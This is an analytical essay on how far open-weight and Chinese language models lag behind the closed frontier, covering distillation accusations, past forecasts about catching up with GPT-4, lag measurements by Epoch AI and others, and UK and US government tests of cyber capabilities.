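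Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers. It alleged that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, and that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Anthropic based these claims on internet addresses, account data and similar traces, which outsiders can't check.

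More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On 8 September, US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

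China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees about its use inside a company, since developers routinely distil their own models, but objects to taking a competitor's outputs against the terms of service. Other critics pointed to Anthropic's own record, and Fortune (2026) mentions a dispute over its collection of Reddit posts. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models, though they have permission to use the weights.

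After US officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over its Kimi K3 model in July, some experts said they saw no proof and credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

The campaigns may well have happened, but they may explain only a small part of Chinese progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 1.5 billion tokens. That is less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and about a ten-thousandth of V3's training text. MiniMax's exchanges would yield more than 100 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model in the last stages of training.

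Anthropic argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such copying and therefore don't prove that export controls are ineffective. This claim has little bearing on who matched GPT-4 in 2024, because the campaigns Anthropic described in February mainly targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which became the main areas of competition later. Chinese developers may also have trained on GPT-4's answers in 2023 and 2024, but the best-documented case from that period is Microsoft's Phi-4, an American model that had GPT-4o as its main teacher model.

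### How much copying can deliver

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold, but it calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but other improvements contributed to that result. Users preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, yet GPT-5-mini does clearly worse on some tests, especially those that require knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Reasoning also seems to need large-scale practice by trial and error, which each developer has to carry out at its own expense.

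A several-fold saving is still large compared with the 7-fold and 21-fold differences between GPT-4 and the Chinese models of mid-2024. Distillation could in principle explain much of either difference, but so could the known changes in data and design. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without the full training sets.

At least one company thought it could do without distillation. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder reportedly forbade researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023, even though this would slow their progress. ByteDance was able to do this because it had enough hardware to train models on GPT-4's scale.

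Distillation mainly produces an access effect, because it lowers the cost of reaching a level of capability that another developer has already reached. A developer that depends on distillation can't start until the teacher model is available. Collecting the teacher's answers and training on them then takes weeks or months, while the leader keeps working. The leader can also lengthen the wait by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

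## What forecasters expected, and what happened

When GPT-4 came out, the best guide to how soon others would match it was how long they had taken to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model seven months later, but outside researchers could not obtain the weights of an equal one for almost two years. Closed models took longer to match GPT-4 than to match GPT-3, while models with downloadable weights took less time. Most forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 underestimated how quickly others would catch up, especially Chinese developers and small models.

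### The precedent of GPT-3

Ben Cottier traced this history in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each was finished, how much compute its training took, what it cost and how many people worked on it. He counted seven of them as GPT-3-like, meaning they predict text, use all their parameters on every token and took at least 1e23 FLOP to train.

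DeepMind produced Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B, built as a copy of GPT-3 and equal to it, was offered to researchers in May 2022, 23 months after the original by Cottier's count. Neither lag is measured in quite the same way as those for GPT-4. Cottier estimates that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine months, so outsiders learned of the model at least sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had also held back its own paper, by about four months, so the time between the two finished models was closer to eleven months than seven.

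The 23-month figure also makes models of the time look more open than they were, because researchers needed Meta's approval to download OPT-175B. BLOOM, a similar model from the research collaboration BigScience, was open to everyone by July 2022. But in mid-November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had released a model for immediate download that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Llama 3.1 405B outperformed the original GPT-4 on nearly everything 16 months after GPT-4's release.

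| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million (90% interval 5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent fell sevenfold in two years. Better hardware may explain most of the fall, since Meta's Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the older V100s used for GPT-3. Cottier calculates that a better balance between model size and training text would have cut the cost by a further factor of about three, but Meta was copying GPT-3's design. After GPT-4, cheaper computing accounted for the smaller part of the saving.

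He concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by expertise. For a typical project, he estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with an uncertainty interval of 3 to 81 times. More money could partly make up for less skill. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, a developer would have needed the staff and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience in training large models would have been enough. Using a model was far cheaper than building one. Running BLOOM for a day, enough to write 150 million words, cost about $240 in computing.

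DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they held back because they had not yet seen how useful such models were, or how predictably the models improved with size. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Numerical estimates of the value of knowing that something can be done are rare. Developers competing with GPT-4 had less to learn about the promise of large models, since everyone had already seen the success of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

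With a lag of seven months, a rival would have released a better model than GPT-4 in October 2023. Claude 3 Opus arrived about five months after that. With a lag of 23 months, a downloadable model equal to GPT-4 would have appeared in February 2025, but Llama 3.1 405B arrived seven months earlier.

Cottier did not expect the pattern to repeat exactly. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less than they had in the previous three years. He also expected models no better than GPT-3 to spread faster. He was right on both counts. OpenAI withheld nearly all the technical details of GPT-4 a few months later, and in 2023 Meta and the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released downloadable models that outperformed GPT-3. But secrecy among the leading developers slowed diffusion less than it might have, because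 Meta and DeepSeek published much of what OpenAI withheld.

### Forecasts about closed rivals

NMorrison (2023) asked users of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, when another model would replace GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena. The question opened on 23 September 2023. The last median forecast was 19 April 2024, and Claude 3 Opus took first place on 26 March. The forecast was off by only 24 days, but forecasters could revise their answers until the end, and Claude 3 had been out for three weeks by then.

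*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023, is a fairer test because it recorded its prediction in advance. It predicted that Google's Gemini would be about as good as GPT-4. It described two outcomes as surprising: Google not demonstrating Gemini by March 2024, or Gemini's average score differing from GPT-4's by more than ten percentage points. The forecast was right about both the date and the quality, as Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and it roughly matched the original GPT-4.

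### Forecasts about downloadable models

On 28 September 2023, Metaculus (2023) opened a question on whether a language model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. This was the closest match to the question of when GPT-4-level weights would become public. It resolved yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. The 108 forecasters ended at 99%, but this isn't evidence of foresight, because the release had already decided the answer.

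A similar question, Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4 before 2027?*, gives a better idea of what people thought beforehand, because the page shows how well the community scored over time. For a yes-or-no question, the site's baseline score is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty earns 100, and the site averages the score over the life of the question. The community earned 22, which corresponds to a steady forecast of about 58%. The real average could have been higher if the months after the early resolution counted as zero. Still, forecasters were far from sure of an event that happened two and a half years before the deadline, so on average they were too slow.

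*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, another forum post, written by one person, was more accurate. It predicted that open models as capable as GPT-4 would appear in 2024, and that training and running models would become at least twice as efficient. The efficiency prediction was correct but very cautious for training, since DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and the price of a question serves as its probability. A January 2025 copy of the page for *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance than GPT-4?* lists prices for several related questions. The table shows these prices beside the models that came closest to deciding each question.

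| Question | Late price of "yes" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% | Llama 3 70B matched the June 2023 GPT-4 on several tests in April |
| Open model matches or beats GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | 83% | Llama 3.1 405B beat the original in July |
| Model as capable as GPT-4 runs on one RTX 4090 by March 2025 | 31–35% | Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4 on two measures in June 2024 |
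| Open model with under 20 billion parameters beats GPT-4 on most language benchmarks by the end of 2024 | 13% | Phi-4 beat it on several tests in December |

By January 2025 the deadlines for the mid-2024 and end-of-2024 questions had passed, so their prices were bets on how each question's author would rule rather than forecasts about technology. The 12% for June 2024 is too low if matching the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on science and mathematics is enough, and reasonable if a model had to match the March version on nearly everything. Without prices from 2023, we can't tell from either question whether traders expected these models.

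### Forecasts about small models and training costs

The question about a single graphics card was still open in January 2025, so its market price of 31% was a real forecast, and probably too low. Gemma 2 27B, which just fits on an RTX 4090 at four bits per parameter, had matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and in Chatbot Arena seven months earlier. Traders may have wanted evidence from more than those two measures, or doubted that the compressed version counted. There was stronger evidence three months after the deadline, when Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, had an Arena rating of 1,351 in Epoch AI's data. That was 76 points above the June 2023 GPT-4, a gap at which voters should prefer the Mistral model about 61% of the time.

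The 13% probability given to a model under 20 billion parameters is harder to fault. Phi-4 beat the original GPT-4 on some tests and lost on others, so whether it won on "most language benchmarks" depends on which ones the judge picks.

People underestimated small models partly because the best models had always grown. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) describes a thousandfold increase in parameters from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then a tenfold increase over the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If growth had continued at that last pace, a frontier model in December 2024 would have had about eight trillion parameters. Erdil estimates that the leading models that month were instead about a tenth the size of GPT-4. Anyone who assumed that matching GPT-4's ability required a model at least as large would have expected it to take years before such a model could run on a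 laptop or a gaming card.

David Friedberg, an investor and a host of the podcast *All-In*, made a more accurate forecast about cost. All-In Predictions (2025), a log of claims made on the show, quotes him as saying in June 2023 that OpenAI had spent $400 million on training models for GPT-4, and that doing the same would cost $5 million to $10 million in 18 months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 18 months later and was better than GPT-4, and its final training run cost $5.6 million.

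Friedberg was right about the final price, but his starting figure is hard to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That implies the cost fell roughly 18-fold or more, while Friedberg's figures imply a 40- to 80-fold drop. His predicted date was a little late, because DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched the original GPT-4 in May 2024 with less than a third of V3's training compute.

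### Whether open models would reach the frontier

Matching a 2023 model is a lower bar than matching the best model of the day. On 10 October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* for each of several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the site annulled the part for 2026.

Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* covered several years. For 2024, the community earned a baseline score of 91.8, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 94% for "no", the correct answer. It did much worse on 2025. A copy of the question from 27 December 2024 gives 15% for January 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028, which are apparently the community's forecasts. In a related Metaculus question, 18 forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model at 20%, whether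 or not an AI won a coding competition in 2024.

These forecasters lost, but they may not have misjudged the technology. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had been available for months, and DeepSeek had released V3 the day before the copy was made. Almost the only thing left to predict was whether such models would count as "frontier". Llama 3.1 had tied with GPT-4o on the ECI, but V3 scored below OpenAI's o1-preview, which was already three and a half months old, so a strict reader could still have defended "no" on the last day of the year.

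Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, expected open models to advance faster than they did. On 14 October 2023 he wrote that open-source AI models "will soon become unbeatable". Manifold traders bet on whether he would be right by the end of 2025 in *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, and gave it a 12% chance in September 2024. By late 2025, traders were discussing a probability of 1%. One of them thought this was too low because the terms also allowed open models to win on cost, and Kimi K2 Thinking was competitive at about a quarter of the price. But LeCun's claim suggests superior ability, and open models have trailed the closed frontier in ability by an average of four months since January 2026.

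Writing in 2024 about DBRX, an open model from the American company Databricks, Jack Clark of Anthropic expected a lasting split between a closed frontier of very powerful models and an open one that cost perhaps a tenth as much to join. His description has held up well on average, but the best open model in July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was expensive, and Meta trained it with more compute than GPT-4 had probably used. DeepSeek-V3 fits the description better, since its training took less than a tenth of Llama's compute.

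In a 2024 forecasting exercise quoted on Manifold, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini put the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B at two years and called this fairly consistent since GPT-2. The two models were released only sixteen months apart. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 23 months before Llama 3.1 came out, so his figure is nearly right if measured from the end of GPT-4's training. Someone who mistook it for the gap between releases would have expected the next open model to catch up much later than it did.

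### Forecasts about China

The most influential sceptics, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023 that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years at least. The article was partly a reply to technology executives. Altman had warned the US Senate in May that regulation could let China make faster progress, and Alexandr Wang, then an AI entrepreneur, had called the American position "relatively precarious". Neither executive gave a number that could be checked against later events.

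Toner and her co-authors gave several reasons for their view. Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. They also depended on foreign chips. Of the Chinese models whose hardware the authors had identified, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. Censorship made it risky to release a chatbot that might discuss forbidden subjects, and draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers check the accuracy of their training data. Much-praised models had also disappointed. Baidu, for example, launched its Ernie Bot with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration.

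Measured by release dates, the lag was shorter than the article predicted. Its range of two to three years meant a date between March 2025 and March 2026, but DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched the original GPT-4 after fourteen months, and Qwen2-72B after fifteen. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training makes the lag to DeepSeek-V2 21 months, close to the lower end of that range. But readers in 2023 would hardly have taken "years, not months" to mean that an equal Chinese model was eleven months away.

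Their estimate had a basis in the previous generation of models. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding, one of the three authors, said that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. The interviewer mentioned hearing that they were now about a year behind, which turned out to be more accurate.

The article's comparison also pointed to a shorter lag. Toner, Xiao and Ding likened Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would fall back if the leaders slowed down. But the cyclist can stay close behind while the leaders keep going. Developers who rely on other people's research find it hard to take the lead, but that research makes it easier to follow, and Meta, Microsoft and others published a great deal of it in 2023 and 2024. Their doubts about Chinese leadership have therefore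 held up better than their estimate of the lag.

Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, seems to have understated the lag, judging by the rest of the industry. He claimed in October 2023 that Baidu had matched GPT-4, which would make the lag seven months, half as long as in the best-documented Chinese cases.

Some traders were more optimistic than the experts, and they were right. NathanpmYoung (2023) had opened the Manifold question *China will make a LLM approximately as good or better than GPT4 before 2025* by April 2023, within three weeks of GPT-4's release. One participant bought "yes" at 68%, apparently in the same year. One small purchase doesn't establish how the whole market priced the question over time, but 68% was far higher than a forecast of "two or three years at least" would justify.

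Metaculus users also seemed confident. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) opened on 30 May 2023 and resolved yes a year later, with a final forecast of 83%. That figure could reflect news from the last few weeks before resolution, such as the release of DeepSeek-V2. The 81% forecast in *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) can be dated more precisely, because the question opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved yes 35 days later. But it resolved almost three months before DeepSeek-V2 was released, when Alibaba's best downloadable model was still short of GPT-4. "Frontier" evidently required less than matching GPT-4 on the tests used here, so forecasters could be right about the question without knowing how long matching GPT-4 would take.

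Doubts about China persisted after Chinese developers had matched GPT-4. In late November 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasters gave a 24% chance that a Chinese model would rank in the top three of Chatbot Arena within twelve months. The same month, the essayist Gwern (2024) suggested that readers check in about eighteen months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. Gwern expected that they would not be, but admitted to having little first-hand knowledge of China. American models still led in 2026, so the sceptical view was correct by that test. But the test measured only who led, and a country could fail it while following only a few months behind. DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed GPT-4o, the month after Gwern wrote.

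Later estimates still depend on what people measure. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's lag at roughly two to three months, down from 12 to 14. The earlier figure matches the time Chinese developers took to reach GPT-4's level. Brookings describes the best Chinese models as at least several months behind. According to State of AI, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed. That finding is about scores, which can be close even when the lag is several months.

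### Questions that nobody could score

The clearest failure among the forecasting questions is Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*. Its author required an open model to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on "at least X" major benchmarks, and promised to specify X later but never did. The rules also required a publicly available codebase, and traders could not agree whether Llama qualified. The question ended without a yes or no, so a trader who had forecast Llama 3.1 perfectly would have earned nothing.

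Traders on Manifold's *Will China be competitive in the LLM race* also understood "competitive" in different ways, so they could disagree and both be right. One was talking about using models, and thought Chinese companies were already competitive because they could download Llama 3.1. Another was talking about selling them, and doubted that Chinese companies would tune their models for American customers as well as American companies did.

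Other questions set a definite test but left unclear which version of GPT-4 a model had to match. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4 by the end of 2024?* required an open model to come within one percentage point of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to instructions. One trader thought that Nvidia's Nemotron, from June 2024, should settle the question if the original GPT-4 counted, and another asked whether GPT-4o was included. The same dispute arose over Chinese models, with a trader arguing that Yi-Large had already beaten the March 2023 version.

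Even questions with exact thresholds could require judgment to resolve. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* used GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks as targets, measured with solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded two of them, scoring 88.6% against 86.4% on MMLU and 96.9% against 96.3% on the ARC science questions, but its prompts contained no solved examples. It had no reported score on the third, HellaSwag, because of possible contamination from leaked questions. The question's author set that test aside, took the Arena ranking into account and resolved the question as yes. The decision was sensible, but a forecaster could not have derived it from the original rules.

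A question based on a single benchmark score was easier to judge but also easier to cheat. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* required only that a model match GPT-4's score of 86.4%. A trader pointed out that a 13-billion-parameter model had technically done this already, because its training data had contained the test material. Llama 3.1 405B later passed the mark too, and its good results on other tests make leaked test material a much less likely explanation for its score.

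## Whether the lag has held for capabilities after GPT-4

Open-weight models took 16 months to beat the original GPT-4 on nearly everything, but they have caught up with later capabilities faster. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in a little over four months, and Chinese developers passed two leading agent models, one in about five months and the other in about six. Most estimates for 2026 put the best open models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, though tests with secret questions suggest a lag of eight to ten months.

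These studies mostly compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Most leading open models since the end of 2024 have been Chinese, so the results are also a fair guide to how far China is behind.

### Reasoning: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which can use its chain of thought to try an approach, check it and start again. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. In the October 2025 release of its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gave o1-preview a score of 134.6, compared with 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader in June 2024. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 140.6. The highest score had therefore risen by 10.6 points in six months, more than in the fifteen months after GPT-4's release.

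DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It had made R1 by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 further, and this took little extra computation. Epoch AI's table lists 3.4e24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0e24 for R1's May 2025 version, less than a fifth more.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a public closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights were released. He finds that R1 was 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

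Cloutier and colleagues find a lag twice as long, 8.5 months. On their combined score for reasoning tests, R1 was still 12.1 points below o1 in January, and DeepSeek closed the gap with its update of 28 May 2025. They measure from the release of o1-preview in September 2024. Measured from the full o1 in December 2024, the updated R1 was between five and six months behind, and it was still a point short on the ECI (139.6 to 140.6). So DeepSeek needed four months to match the preview on some tests and perhaps twice as long to match o1 more broadly. Either way, the lag was much shorter than for GPT-4.

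### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cloutier and colleagues treat agents as the third era of language models, after early scaling and reasoning. They chose four tests for this era, covering software engineering, online research and office work, and picked recent ones partly because models are less likely to have memorised them. They set the best result of the era at 100, scored the other models relative to it and gave the four tests equal weight in the average. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware people would have used for each open model when it came out.

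Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up with each era's first closed model has halved from one era to the next.

The halving depends on which models are used to measure the lag. In the first era, the lag runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B about 17 months later. But Llama scored 86 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker open model had probably passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. On the ECI, Llama 3 70B had done so by April 2024, after 13 or 14 months. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on these tests, so a lag of six months is as defensible as 4.8. With those two changes, the lags are roughly 13, 8.5 and 6 months. The lag still shrinks, but by about a third each time, and three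 observations are weak evidence for any trend.

Cloutier and colleagues caution that picking one leading model for each date is subjective, and that developers can raise their scores on a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. They still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, scores higher on their combined measure.

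They also consider the objection that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which would make their rivals look faster. They reply that long delays before release are not new. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, its 114-day wait before releasing Fable was shorter than OpenAI's 218-day wait for GPT-4. But a 114-day delay matters more when lags are short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 five weeks after Fable 5 came out, which was five months after Mythos may have finished training.

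A different measure of agents gives a similar answer. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, and finds open models 4.4 months behind. It has the task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months, so at any given date they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is a good reason to use the fit only to describe the present lag, not to predict future lags.

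### How an average of three months fits with sixteen for GPT-4

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That average seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4's long lead, which falls entirely within the same period.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI averages. It draws one line for the best score of any model over time and another for the best open model, then measures the time between them at each level of the index. The average is over levels of capability, so a long wait at one level counts no more than a short wait at another. GPT-4 scored 126 in that analysis, and by June 2024 the top score had risen only to 130. More than a year of the period therefore corresponds to just a few points on the scale. Open models later passed through many more levels, up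 to about 140, with much shorter waits. Suppose the average covered 14 one-point steps. If the first took 14 months and each of the others 2.7, the result would be 3.5 months:

(14 + 13 × 2.7) / 14 ≈ 3.5

Epoch AI also uses a lenient definition of catching up, which counts an open model as equal when its score is not significantly lower. By this definition, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, so the measured lag ends there rather than with Llama 3.1.

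Raschka gives a lag of only 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, because he counts back to the first closed model that was as good. This method measures how old an open model's abilities are. Counting forward from a closed model, which gives 16 months for GPT-4, is the better way to estimate when today's best closed model will have an open equal.

For its update in May 2026, Epoch AI changed the method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher actual score raised the average to six months.

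The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind, because the methods differ and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval. Counting day by day also includes the time before the next open release, when the lag grows by a day every day.

Missing test results can also distort the comparison. In the October 2025 data, the highest-scoring open model was the updated R1, more than four points below OpenAI's o3 from April. Epoch AI warned that this probably exaggerated the gap, because it had too few results to score several newer open models. Later results supported this. By May 2026, Epoch AI had scored a Qwen3 model from July 2025 at 145.8, within two points of o3's 147.3, so Alibaba had come close to o3 about three months after its release.

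Epoch AI adds that its May figure may be too low, partly because closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

### Cyber capabilities and the government tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, have independently tested Chinese open models. Both measured hacking ability, where the lag determines how long defenders have to prepare.

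AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

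The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

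A cheaper model can still be attractive. A 100-million-token attempt at one of these networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees closely (Z.ai is Zhipu's new name). CAISI judges the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Zhipu's published scores. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so refusals should not have held them back much.

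By October the estimated lag was longer again. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) uses a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160. Epoch AI places that above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The best closed model had meanwhile reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

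This doesn't necessarily mean Chinese developers had slowed down since AISI's tests. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 in August, so its lag was probably closer to five months when it came out, and the rest is waiting time. But AISI had warned that its result might not hold for the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On Epoch AI's index, no open model had matched either of them after six months. GPT-4 was also a large jump, and averages over many small steps may be of little use in predicting how long the next large one will take to match.

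### The dispute over training to the test

Private tests guard against leaked questions and, to a lesser extent, against practice on similar tasks.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. For each test, it sets score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. This produces about 110 lags. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, the opposite of the trend that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

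The private tests may overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid Chinese companies' own services and use other hosts, where faulty set-ups can make an open model perform worse. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests. The private and public tests also differ in content, since all three pure reasoning tests are private. But developers can also practise for the kinds of task in private tests, so the lag in ordinary work could be even longer.

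CAISI ran both private and public tests on the same models, so its results allow a closer comparison. In PortBench, its private software test, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden checks are then run on the result. In SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, a model tries to fix reported faults in real software.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
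|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults) | yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | no | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | yes | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 points on the private one. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

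Part of that contrast arises because scores on the public test are already high, so it is weaker evidence of training to the test than it looks. Comparing the odds of success (the share passed divided by the share failed) partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, so a contrast remains. Opus 4.8's odds, however, are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. ExploitBench is public and still shows a wide gap, so secrecy can't be the only reason the gaps differ between tests. One private test isn't enough to show how much of the difference secrecy explains.

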